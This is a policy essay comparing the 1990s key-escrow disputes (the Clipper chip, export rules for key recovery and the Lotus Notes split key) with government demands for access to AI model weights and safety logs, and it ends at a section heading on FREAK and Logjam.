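# Does the key-escrow experience predict the costs of government access to AI model internals and safety logs?

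## Key escrow and what AI developers hold

In key escrow, someone holds a copy of a decryption key, or the means to rebuild it, so that a person other than the user can read the data. Lawyers had long used "escrow" for a deed or money left with a neutral party under fixed rules. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) dates the word's arrival in cryptography to April 1993, when the US government announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys two federal agencies would hold for use in wiretaps. Officials pressed for some version of key escrow for much of the decade. Cryptographers answered that whoever held the keys would become a single point of compromise, meaning one key, store or access channel whose breach exposes everything it protects.

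Governments now seek access to AI models and to the records developers keep about them. Opponents often cite the 1990s dispute over key escrow as a warning. The warning may be sound, but that dispute was over encryption keys, and most of what an AI developer holds is not a key, so the costs identified then do not automatically apply to AI.

### Keys, copies and splits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can turn it back into readable text. In a toy version, Ana wants to send Ben a client's bank balance, 5208 dollars, and they share a secret key, 7391. Ana adds the two numbers to get 12599, drops the leading 1, and sends 2599. Ben subtracts the key, adds 10,000 because the result is negative, and gets 5208. An eavesdropper who sees 2599 learns nothing about the balance, because every four-digit balance fits some key. Real ciphers use far longer keys and, unlike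 this one, can safely reuse a key for a great deal of text.

An escrow agent holds a copy of 7391 and releases it on an authorised request. Police who have recorded 2599 and obtained a court order can collect the key and read the balance, but so can anyone who bribes, tricks or burgles the agent. The National Research Council wrote that escrow adds "an access path that can be compromised". How much that matters depends on the comparison. An escrowed telephone was more secure than the ordinary telephone of 1996, which an eavesdropper could tap in the basement with alligator clips, but less secure than the same telephone without escrow.

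No single agent has to hold the whole key. Under secret sharing, Ana gives one agent a random number, 2648, and another agent 4743. The two numbers add up to her key, 7391, but neither reveals it alone. Other schemes let any three of five agents rebuild the key, and Denning and Branstad (1997), in *A Taxonomy for Key Recovery Encryption Systems*, list a design in which the agents decrypt together and never release their pieces. The National Research Council judged that a split key is harder to steal from its holders than a whole one, but that the overall risk is still higher than with no outside holder. It also found no right number of agents, because a few make a "big, fat target", while having many leaves less of the security budget for each one.

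Ana and Ben could protect themselves further by using a fresh key for every message and destroying it afterwards. A thief who takes Friday's key then cannot open Thursday's message. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Escrow conflicts with it because an agent who must be able to open old recordings has to keep the old keys. Draft US criteria from the mid-1990s would have required agents to keep them for as long as investigators might need them.

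Key recovery is the broader 1990s term for any mechanism that gives a third party the key or the readable text. In some of these designs, the agent never stores the key 7391. Ana's software encrypts it with the agent's own key and attaches the result to the message, so the agent guards one master key instead of many separate keys. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), a report by eleven cryptographers and security specialists, treated all the variants alike because each leaves a highly sensitive secret that someone has to guard for a long time.

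An organisation can also hold recovery keys for its own data, which is called self-escrow. Banks had bought systems with a similar function for years before Clipper, so that they could read their own encrypted files years later. A company that keeps its own keys still has to obey a court order, but it knows when someone has used one. Officials' requirements, as Abelson and colleagues described them, called for enough separation inside a self-escrowing company to keep the owners of the keys from learning that they had been used.

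If a key leaks, Ana and Ben can choose another to protect later messages. A thief who recorded old messages can still read them, though, and in Clipper's case a new key meant a new chip, because the factory fixed the key for the life of the chip. Once a stranger knows that the client has 5208 dollars, a new key doesn't help, because nobody can recall data that a stranger has copied.

### What an AI developer can already read

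Only the two callers could understand an encrypted telephone call. Escrow was needed because the telephone company had nothing useful to give the police. By contrast, a commercial AI model has to receive the user's question in readable form, so the company that runs the model can ordinarily read it too. That company also made most of the other things a government might ask for.

| What a government might want | Can the developer already read it? | What a leaked copy does |
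|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Yes, as a file, though nobody can read the model's behaviour straight off the numbers | Lets the thief run the model and train away its safeguards |
| Live internal access, meaning the ability to run the model and watch the activity inside it | Yes, but only what staff choose to record outlasts the run | Exposes whatever the model was processing at the time |
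| Source code for training and running the model | Yes | Shows rivals the methods and attackers the flaws |
| User logs: prompts, outputs and the actions of AI agents | Usually | Exposes users' private affairs for good |
| Reasoning records, the text a model writes on the way to an answer | Usually, even where users see only a summary | Exposes much the same as user logs, and helps rivals imitate the model |
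| Test results and incident records | Yes, since its own staff and systems produce them | Gives attackers a list of weaknesses, some of which the developer can still fix |

A model's internals are its weights, internal activity and code. Records of use, reasoning, tests and incidents are safety logs when a developer keeps them to show how the model behaved.

The exceptions are mostly in the user logs. A developer that publishes its weights cannot see what other people do with them. One that deletes a business customer's prompts as soon as it has answered them has nothing to hand over later. Some models run inside a customer's closed network. Anthropic's Claude was going into Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions by November 2024, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), and the developer's ordinary staff probably don't have free access to the logs there. A developer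 can also process prompts in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can work on data its operator cannot read. In these cases a demand for readable logs comes close to a 1990s escrow demand, since someone would have to build a means of access or start keeping data that is not now kept. Elsewhere the means of access already exists, and a hacker or a dishonest employee can try to use it whether or not any government asks for access.

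### Four things "access" can mean

Critics of key recovery in the 1990s warned that it would give thieves a new way in, tempt insiders, keep old messages readable, and add a great deal of complexity and expense. Industry also feared losing foreign sales, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that this fear did more to end the policy than any technical objection. Which of these problems to expect when a government gains access to an AI developer depends on the kind of access, and there are at least four kinds.

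In the mildest form of access, the developer keeps records and answers requests. The EU's AI Act imposes roughly this duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the law's term for frontier models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, these providers must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They send out the reports but keep the underlying systems and their keys. The 1990s problem most likely to recur here is a new form of the loss of forward secrecy, since thieves could steal logs that the developer would otherwise have deleted.

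A developer could instead encrypt its logs and hold an audit key for the regulator's use. (An audit key is a key or credential that lets a regulator or auditor open protected logs or reach a model's internals.) This is close to self-escrow, and the case for it is stronger than the case for Clipper was. Abelson and colleagues granted that key recovery has some commercial use for stored files, but saw hardly any for live calls. Logs are stored files, and a developer may well want a spare key to them for its own reasons. But one key that opens every log is still a single point of compromise, wherever it is kept. The National Research Council also worried that a criminal investigation might target the executives who controlled a company's keys. A regulator would routinely face a similar problem, because it would rely on the honesty of the developer it was auditing.

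A regulator might also use its own login to access the developer's systems, on the premises or over a network. The data stays in place, and the developer can monitor the session and end it. However, thieves could steal the login, and the harm would depend on what it allows. A login that can only put test questions to a model exposes fairly little, but one that can download the weights is, for practical purposes, as sensitive as a copy of them. The wiretapping equipment in telephone networks is a closer precedent for this arrangement than Clipper.

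The last possibility is that the regulator, or an agent acting for it, holds its own copy. This looks most like escrow in the legal sense, but it differs most from key escrow in one respect, which is that a copy of the weights or logs is the valuable thing itself. Someone who stole Clipper keys still had to intercept the calls, while someone who steals weights needs only computers to run them on, and the developer cannot make the stolen weights useless by issuing new ones. The agent could encrypt its copy and split the key among several holders, which would reduce the problem to guarding a key until someone had to decrypt the copy to use it.

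### Earlier comparisons with the encryption disputes

Writers on AI policy have looked to cryptography since at least 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested that controls on AI might come to resemble past controls on encryption. AI and encryption both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. Several later comparisons are about exports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens published weights to the encryption code that US export controls failed to contain, because anyone could copy it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the same history to a June 2026 US Commerce Department order requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. These arguments concern whether a government can stop software from spreading,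 and have little bearing on the safety of a secret that a government requires someone to hold.

Other comparisons concern government pressure on companies. In *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, a short history from the law firm Jones Walker, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) connect Clipper to the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple bypass an iPhone's protections and the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 over limits on the military use of Claude. In all three cases, they argue, changing a safety feature for one powerful user creates weaknesses for everyone. This is true of ciphers but needs more argument for Claude, since a special arrangement for one customer need not alter what the others receive. Galligan provides some of that argument in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*: others could steal or copy a less restricted Claude, or demand it for themselves. Galligan also concedes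 that the parallel is imperfect, because a person either has a decryption key or does not, while a model's limits are fuzzy and people already find ways around them. The Pentagon was also asking for fewer restrictions on its use of a model, not for access to Anthropic's records.

A few works discuss issues closer to key escrow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions Clipper when discussing how governments might misuse monitoring features in AI chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) regards on-chip inspection as at least a government-mandated vulnerability and at worst a backdoor for surveillance. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) mentions key escrow by name. It focuses on AI assistants that read encrypted messages, because access built for a helpful assistant could also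 be used to track its users.

Comparisons that examine audit keys or safety logs in detail are hard to find. Even Galligan, who recommends "immutable logging" with independent review as part of a compromise with the Pentagon, does not address who would guard the logs.

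## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. If both callers had one, pressing a button encrypted the call. The box used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher with 56-bit keys. Matt Blaze, then a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that nobody could feasibly listen in using the technology of the time, even with a warrant.

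The FBI took the device seriously because it was cheap and easy to use. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions 1993), a partly declassified briefing that the FBI's director sent to the White House in February 1993, put the price at about 1,000 dollars, half what government agencies paid for similar telephones. AT&T expected to have made 10,000 by April. The National Security Agency (NSA) had a chip that could replace the device's DES chip. It used a stronger cipher and gave investigators access. The FBI proposed that the government buy 9,000 telephones with the NSA chip for about 9 million dollars, using money from forfeited assets. AT&T agreed to switch chips and recalled the DES models.

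Blaze says the NSA drew up the escrow plan in a hurry once it learned of AT&T's telephone. The plan may have been hurried, but the cipher was older. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the federal standard for the chip, cites an NSA report on the cipher from May 1991, a year before AT&T finished testing the telephone. The White House announced Clipper on April 16, 1993, and the government adopted the standard in February 1994. Use was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

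### What the chip sent with each call

Suppose Ana calls Ben and both have Clipper telephones. The two devices first agree on a session key, an 80-bit number used only for this call. The chip in each phone then encrypts and decrypts speech with that key, using an NSA cipher called Skipjack. The key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there are about 16.8 million times as many keys to try.

The NSA kept Skipjack secret because, as Denning and Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), anyone who had the design could have built the strong cipher without the escrow. Denning was one of the outside cryptographers whom the government invited to inspect Skipjack. The group reported no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor or of a break by any known method. Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper is therefore an insiders' account,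 and it expressly does not assess how well the safeguards would work.

Two more keys sat permanently in each chip. The unit key belonged to that chip alone, while all the chips that could talk to one another shared a family key. Neither encrypted any speech. Ana's chip used them to build the Law Enforcement Access Field, a 128-bit block that it sent to Ben's chip at the start of the call. The block had three parts:

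- the session key, encrypted with Ana's unit key (80 bits)
- her chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum, a short number computed from the other data so that a receiving chip could detect tampering (16 bits)

Ana's chip then encrypted the whole block again with the family key, which every chip shared. To get the session key, an eavesdropper therefore had to decrypt this outer layer and then an inner layer that used a key specific to Ana's chip. Ben's chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a block that passed its check.

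The government kept a copy of every unit key, split into two parts. NIST held one part and a computing division of the Treasury held the other. Rebuilding a key meant combining its parts by exclusive-or, a binary counterpart of the addition that rebuilt Ana's key in the earlier example. A thief with only one part would therefore still have to guess all 80 bits.

### What an investigator needed to read a call

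Denning and Smid describe the procedure as it stood in mid-1994. An investigator who wanted to hear Ana's call had to do the following, in order:

1. Obtain legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and take it to the telephone company, which would route Ana's line to a government monitoring site.
2. Run the encrypted call through a Decrypt Processor, a personal computer with a special board. Officials from two further bodies, the family key agents, had each loaded half of the family key into it. The machine removed the outer layer of the access field and displayed the serial number of Ana's chip.
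3. Send both escrow agents a certificate giving that serial number, the source and duration of the legal authority, and the serial number of the Decrypt Processor. A government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised.
4. Wait for the agents' officers to take floppy disks from their safes and carry them to the site by hand, two officers from each agent. They would check that they had come to the right machine and load the disks.
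5. Have the machine join the halves into Ana's unit key, use that to recover the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

Even when the police requested Ana's unit key for a single call, the key opened the access field in every call her telephone made or received, including calls the police had recorded while waiting for the disks. The key also exposed Ben's side of the conversation, because both ends used the same session key. When the wiretap authority expired, an officer had to give the command that erased the key, and the agents were to alert the Justice Department if they received no confirmation.

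This was slow, and officials planned to automate it. In the final system, the agents' computers would send the halves over a network, protected by encryption and digital signatures. Officials aimed to let an investigator start decrypting within two hours of the certificate's arrival. Even so, the change would have removed one advantage of the interim arrangement, which kept the halves on floppy disks in double-locked safes that nobody could access remotely.

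### Where one theft would have exposed many users

The FBI recognised the main danger before the public had heard of Clipper. Its February 1993 briefing warned that the list of chip keys "provides access to all Clipper secured devices" and that anyone who obtained it might listen without authority. Splitting the list between two escrow agents was meant to prevent this. The agents also encrypted both halves with another key, which could be rebuilt only from numbers that each agent held separately. The contents of NIST's safes would therefore have been useless on their own. A thief who emptied both agencies' safes would still have needed the secret algorithms and the family key, which the escrow agents never held, but could then have decrypted any Clipper call he intercepted.

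The split was weakest when the keys were made. NIST's standard requires each half to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". But in the working system that Denning and Smid describe, the agents brought random numbers to a secure room, where a single workstation used them to generate each whole unit key and both of its halves. During a session, that workstation held both halves of each key it generated, as well as the family key. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour, so a thief who had tampered with the workstation could have collected close to a thousand unit keys in an eight-hour day. Officers from both agencies watched the session, ran a program to erase the keys afterwards and locked up the hard disks, but watching does little to stop software that secretly copies the keys as it processes them.

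The Decrypt Processor recombined the two halves of each key. A theft from it would have exposed only the telephones under surveillance and the people on the other end of their calls. Only one prototype existed in 1994, but if Clipper had spread, police forces around the country would have wanted their own, and the designers were already planning for users without security clearances.

The family key was less valuable to a thief than the list of unit keys, but harder to protect. It was in every chip, behind tamper-resistant packaging, and in every working Decrypt Processor. Two agents held its halves separately, but copies of both halves were kept in one locked box inside the safe at the programming site, and one copy of each had arrived by overnight mail. Someone who stole the family key and learned the secret algorithms could have read the serial numbers on every intercepted Clipper call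 and worked out which telephones were calling each other. The speech would have stayed secret, because the unit keys still protected the session keys. Denning and Smid note that the thief could also have built devices that worked with real Clipper telephones but gave investigators no access. Recovering from such a theft would have meant replacing every chip in the family, since the family key, like the unit key, was fixed for the life of the chip.

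### Blaze's finding of 1994

In 1994 Blaze found a flaw, unrelated to stolen keys, that made the front page of the *New York Times*. He was investigating how the chip made a user send the access field and whether a user could get round it, questions that did not depend on trusting the government. The NSA had given him samples of a newer device, a plug-in computer card code-named Tessera. Its chip did everything Clipper did, but it also accepted commands directly from a computer. The agency agreed that he could publish what he found.

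Ben's chip does not have Ana's unit key, so when it receives an access field from her, it cannot check whether the encrypted session key inside is the real one. It can only check the 16-bit checksum against the session key and the starting value for the call, both of which it already has. If Ana tests random 128-bit blocks on her own card, about one in 65,536 will pass by chance, because a 16-bit checksum has only that many possible values.

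Finding one takes 65,536 trials on average, which Denning and Smid put at about 42 minutes. Ana can then send the false block with her message. Ben's device accepts it and decrypts the message normally, but an investigator who opens the block finds a meaningless serial number and no usable session key. Ana thus keeps the full strength of Skipjack without giving the government access. Blaze had not broken the cipher or obtained any escrowed key, so other users' calls were as safe from eavesdroppers as before.

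Officials replied that the trick was impractical on the telephone, since few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection. AT&T's telephone also had no outside connection for testing blocks and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. The delay mattered less for email, where the planned remedy was a counter that would pause or lock a card after too many bad blocks. A longer checksum of 32 bits would have taken about five years to beat at the same speed, but the three parts already filled the 128-bit block.

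This result is easy to overstate. Clipper's designers conceded that criminals could avoid it by using other encryption. They worried about a device that could evade escrow while still communicating with law-abiding Clipper users, and Blaze had shown how to make one for email. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016), Blaze called the flaws comparatively minor and said that they could have been patched. He thought the expensive hardware and the central key database were larger problems, and said the database "amplified the risks extraordinarily" even though two agencies shared it.

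Still, the Clipper chip had a drawback besides the risk of key theft. The government was asking the public to accept a new store of sensitive keys in exchange for access that a technically able user could disable. AI safety logs could have the same problem if an auditor can check only that a record has the right form, and not that it matches what the model did.

### Few buyers

AT&T was the only company that built a full product around Clipper. The chip cost 26 dollars with its keys installed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, but the finished telephone attachment sold for more than 1,000 dollars. Blaze says in the caption to a photograph of one, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. The 9,000 units in the FBI's plan are probably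 the best guide to the scale of the experiment. Crypto Museum considers the chip defunct by 1996, although NIST did not formally withdraw the standard until 2015.

Blaze attributes the poor sales mostly to economics. By the 1990s a computer could encrypt in software at almost no extra cost, but Clipper required users to buy special hardware. Users also had to trust a secret cipher and leave a copy of their key with the government. The effects of price and distrust are hard to separate because every Clipper telephone combined the special hardware with the secret cipher and key escrow.

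### Why the policy ended

The telephone failed before the policy ended, though accounts of Clipper often treat the two as one event. Officials kept promoting escrow in revised forms, with private key holders and export incentives, until late 1997. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the Royal Holloway, University of London study that credits industry's fear of losing foreign sales, is mainly about why they stopped then. It draws on archives and on interviews in early 2021 with eleven participants in the dispute.

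The strongest support for the study's conclusion comes from Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's interagency committee on encryption and called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, also gave weight to the companies' resistance, though he did not think any single cause was enough. He said everyone understood that the scheme could not work without manufacturers' cooperation. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, agreed that the argument about foreign markets had been decisive but doubted that it was sound. He suggested that the keys for a product sold in Turkey could have been escrowed there, and said "nobody looked too closely" at whether customers would accept that. The study is therefore better evidence that officials believed the argument than that escrow would have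 ruined exports.

France supported the American position on key escrow, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. These decisions may well have ended the later escrow policy, but they came too late to explain why so few people had bought a Clipper telephone.

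Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in 2003 that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress was about to force it to by passing a bill to free encryption from controls. The Royal Holloway study finds little support for this earlier explanation. Congress considered bills on both sides but passed none, and the people interviewed did not treat the deadlock as decisive.

Officials in the executive branch disagreed with one another. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, recalled President Clinton saying in late 1997 that industry had the better argument but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution. The officials interviewed still disagree about how much influence industry and the courts had. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, did not think industry had much. He said the main influences were court rulings against the export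 rules and public anger over privacy. But McConnell said the policy papers sent to the President never presented those cases as relevant to escrow.

None of the eleven volunteers named Blaze's finding as the decisive factor, and the dates support them, since the policy lasted another three years. The study favors industry as the decisive factor, which seems to me the best reading of thin evidence, but eleven people's memories of events a quarter-century earlier cannot settle the question. Several of them had lobbied for industry or against escrow and had reason to think their efforts had mattered, as the study acknowledges in more general terms.

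### No recorded theft

There is no recorded theft of keys from either escrow agent. In September 1994, Denning and Smid reported that the agents had not yet released any operational keys, even to investigators, so more than a year after Clipper was announced, the release procedure had not been tried in a real wiretap.

This is very weak evidence about whether escrow was safe. The chance of a theft depends partly on what the thief stands to gain, and the stolen keys would have given access to only a few thousand telephones, most of them still in their boxes. A foreign intelligence service would have had to either steal from two agencies and obtain the family key or compromise the programming workstation, and then intercept calls that hardly anyone was making. If Clipper had become the national standard, the same safes would have held the keys to millions of private conversations, and far more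 people would have had reason to steal them. The safeguards also never had to handle a heavy flow of police requests, when tired officers and hurried certificates would have begun to cause mistakes.

Clipper's collapse is therefore much better evidence about what customers will buy, and about how hard it is to keep a key divided when some machine has to hold the whole key, than about the risk of theft. Neither the collapse nor the lack of a theft shows whether the designers or the critics were right about that risk, because evidence about theft has to come from access systems that people actually used.

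## Export rules that traded key recovery for stronger encryption, 1996 to 2000

Most Clipper telephones went unused, but a great many people used software that US export rules had shaped. Until the end of 1996, the State Department classed encryption as a munition and generally refused to let companies export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an eavesdropper who has recorded a message can try them all. Kaufman (1996) warned in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, a paper on the office program Lotus Notes, that faster processors were putting such a search within reach of more and more attackers.

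The limit applied only to exports. Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but officials expected the limit to affect products sold there too. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of the same program. This gave the government something to bargain with, and from late 1996 it offered to relax the limit for companies that committed to key recovery.

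Export-grade encryption used deliberately short keys, which weakened a product against everybody, including thieves and foreign spies. Key recovery kept the key long and gave a chosen party a way around it. The National Research Council complained in 1996 that some people in the debate treated escrowed encryption as weak encryption, although the designers of every scheme proposed by then had intended it to be very strong against anyone without authorised access. An attacker with enough computing power can break a short key, but needs a stolen key or a dishonest keyholder to get through a well-made key recovery system.

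### The bargain of December 1996

The Clinton administration announced its plan on October 1, 1996. Markoff (1996) wrote in the next day's *New York Times* article, *Compromise Is Offered on Computer Security Codes*, that the plan might end all export restrictions for companies that accepted a new way for investigators to unscramble messages. An alliance led by IBM was recommending the system, and the CIA had approved it.

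Executive Order 13026 followed in November. It prepared the way for moving commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, and it named a key recovery infrastructure as something export controls could promote. It also ruled out industry's main complaint, that controls were pointless if foreign rivals already sold the same thing, although exporters of other goods could use that argument. In the order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about those products could not go before the public or a court without exposing classified information.

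The detailed rule, printed in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30, gave exporters three ways to avoid applying for an ordinary licence:

| Product | Longest key | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software without key recovery | 40 bits | Pass a one-time review, in as little as seven working days |
| Other products without key recovery | 56 bits | Pass a review and submit a plan for building or selling key recovery products, then report progress every six months until the end of 1998 |
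| Products with key recovery | No set limit | Pass a review and name an approved recovery agent, by the end of 1998 at the latest |

The key-recovery trade appealed to exporters partly because it offered faster approval. An ordinary licence often took several months, according to a Congressional Research Service (2000) report on the economics of export controls.

The 56-bit offer was odd because the exported product contained no key recovery. The exporter instead promised key recovery in later products. Customers abroad got a real improvement, since a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to search as a 40-bit key.

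The rule was stricter about the agents who would hold the keys. According to the Federal Register, an agent had to release a key within two hours of a lawful government request, the same target Clipper's planners had set for themselves. Staff with access needed either a clean criminal and credit record or a Secret clearance, and the agent had to give the government their names, birth dates and social security numbers. The agent also had to keep secret whose keys it held and whether anyone had asked for them. A company could hold its own keys if the people in charge of them were independent of the rest of the organisation.

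To avoid a single point of compromise, the criteria required agents to ensure that no failure by one person, procedure or mechanism could expose the keys. But they only suggested ways of doing this, such as splitting keys or having several people control access. An agent did not have to encrypt the keys it stored. It could instead take "reasonable measures" such as locking the doors and limiting who knew the combinations. Clipper's agents had done much more to protect keys. An agent that discovered a compromise had to tell the Commerce Department promptly, but the criteria did not require it to tell the people whose messages the keys could open.

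### Many promises and few products

The IBM-led group called itself the Key Recovery Alliance. A *Joint Press Announcement* named eleven founding members, among them Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Sun and the delivery company UPS. The members said they wanted recovery systems that suited businesses and could lead governments to ease their restrictions. By December another 29 members had joined, according to a press release reposted as *KRA_gak* (1996). The alliance also aimed to make products with key recovery work alongside products without it, which suggests members did not expect key recovery to dominate the market.

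In the first eight months under the new rule, 37 companies submitted commitment plans. The Commerce Department had approved 32 and rejected none. In that time only eight companies asked it to review key recovery products, and it approved three. Eight months is a short time to develop a product, but companies were readier to promise key recovery than to sell it. The promise also required little paperwork. *Encryption Items* (1998), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, estimated 40 hours for each marketing plan and eight for each progress report. A plan and three reports would have taken 64 hours, less than two weeks' work for one person, though a company also had to spend enough on development to meet its milestones.

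Forty-five parties commented on the bureau's 1996 rule. Many found the criteria for agents and products too bureaucratic and legalistic, and several objected to the six-month reviews. The bureau responded in September 1998 by letting companies export products of any key length to banks in listed countries without a key recovery plan. Banks had a strong case because they needed to protect very large transfers and regulators already watched them closely.

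Exporters who had not yet named a recovery agent had until December 31, 1998 to do so. On that day the Bureau of Export Administration published a new rule that removed this requirement. The rule also abolished the commitment plans and the six-month reviews, and freed 56-bit products for export to most of the world. Subsidiaries of US companies could now receive encryption of any strength, as could insurers, hospitals and online shops in many countries.

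The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from January 14, 2000, let companies sell encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to any non-government customer outside seven states that the US accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could also sell widely sold retail products to foreign governments. The special licence exception for key recovery products remained in the rules, but most exporters no longer had a reason to use it. A company that had ignored the 1996 offer and waited three years could now export strong encryption without building key recovery.

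### Lotus Notes and its split key

Lotus had reached its own compromise with the government before the 1996 bargain. The International Edition of Notes, its program for email and shared documents, had to comply with the 40-bit limit, but Lotus wanted to give foreign customers more protection. Kaufman describes the solution, which Lotus introduced with Release 4 and sometimes called 64/40.

When a user encrypted a document, the program generated a random 64-bit key. It then encrypted 24 of those bits with an RSA public key from the US government and attached the result to the document. Only the holder of the matching private key could decrypt that result. According to a description of Notes quoted by Cordian (1998), the holder was the NSA.

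An outsider who intercepted the document had to search 2^64 possible keys, about 18 quintillion. The NSA could decrypt the attached field to recover 24 bits of the key, which left 2^40 keys to search, about 16.8 million times fewer. If the agency's computer could search those 2^40 keys in an hour, an outsider with the same computer would have needed about 1,900 years to search all 2^64.

Lotus also addressed the problem Blaze had found in Clipper, where the receiving chip could not distinguish a real access field from a fake. The recipient's copy of Notes had the whole document key, so it could encrypt the same 24 bits again and compare the result with the field it had received. If they differed, it did not decrypt the document. Users could still bypass this check, but only by altering the software at both ends.

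This check created another risk. The 24 bits have only 16.8 million possible values, so an eavesdropper could have encrypted each one with the public key until he found a match. He would then have had only 40 bits left to search, just like the NSA. To prevent this, the program had to mix a random number into the field before encrypting it, and send that number to the recipient in encrypted form. If the program had sent the number openly, an eavesdropper could still have found the 24 bits without stealing the private key.

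For Notes, the NSA held one private key rather than a database of users' keys. Anyone who stole that key could have cut the protection on every confidential document that relied on it from 64 bits to 40 at once, including documents recorded years earlier. The thief would still have had to intercept each document and search for its key separately. At an hour a search, one computer would have needed about six weeks for a thousand documents.

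Every user would have needed new software to replace the stolen key, because its public half was built into the program. Back (2002), in *(old note contd.) lotus-notes NSA key as PGP key*, a posting to a cryptography mailing list, published the public half, which he had extracted. It was 760 bits long, and the program listed its owner as "Big Brother", of the organisation "MiniTruth", after the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

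The NSA's private key could also be calculated instead of stolen. Anyone who can factor an RSA public key, meaning split it into the two prime numbers behind it, can calculate the private key. Back ran a simple factoring program on the NSA's public key for a few weeks without success. In December 2009, however, researchers factored a 768-bit number of the same kind. From then on, a team with similar resources could have factored the NSA's 760-bit key and read Notes documents from the 1990s.

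Even so, the scheme limited the damage from a theft, because someone who stole the private key would still have had to carry out a 40-bit search to read a message. Ordinary export products offered only that much protection against anyone, so until such a theft, Notes users abroad were much better protected than users of those products. The private key also could not be used to impersonate users, because the keys Notes used for checking identity did not carry the field that it decrypted. Lotus's North American customers had a version without the field, but their messages to users abroad were not fully protected, because the two editions used the strongest protection that both supported.

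Lotus Notes combined a shortened key with key recovery, so anyone who stole the NSA's recovery key would have had only the short key left to break.

### Forecasts of lost sales

Companies complained that they were losing foreign customers because of the rules, a worry that has returned over AI chips. The San Francisco Examiner's *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996) reported one of the first large estimates, that US companies would lose as much as 30 percent of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, had sponsored the study behind it. The estimate covered sales of whole computer systems, so it depended on how many customers would reject an entire system because of its encryption.

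The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published its own cost forecast in April 1998. Its low estimate was 35 billion dollars over five years, as relayed in Gillogly's *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (1998). Erik Olbeter, the study's main author, called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry. It included indirect losses, such as those incurred when security worries kept companies from moving to cheaper networks. A news item by Jonathan Gregg, included in McCullagh's mailing-list posting *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (1998), gave the high estimate as 96 billion dollars, or 140 billion including the cost of a key escrow system.

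The difference between those last two figures puts the cost of key escrow itself at 44 billion dollars over five years, or 8.8 billion a year. Gregg cited the study alongside a Congressional Budget Office estimate of between 200 million and 2 billion dollars a year in costs to consumers. The two bodies may have counted different things, but the think tank's figure is more than four times the top of the official range and 44 times the bottom, so neither is a firm basis for policy.

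Lost sales also overstate the loss to a country. Workers who do not build a product for export can usually build something else, so the true cost is what the country would have gained from the trade. The Congressional Research Service made this point in 2000 and estimated that all US export controls, on everything from machine tools to synthetic materials, caused a yearly loss of between $500 million and $14 billion, though it said some economists would raise the estimate. The think tank's high forecast, spread over five years, comes to more than $19 billion a year for encryption alone.

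Later evidence cannot settle the matter, because the government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000. The industry forecast was for 2000, and the think tank's five-year forecast still had three years left. The limited evidence from the time suggests smaller losses. The Commerce Department and the NSA had studied foreign encryption products in 1995 and had not found strong ones widely available. However, both agencies were defending the controls, and the market was changing quickly. The forecasts are more useful for explaining why officials relented than for estimating what key recovery would have cost.

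### FREAK and Logjam

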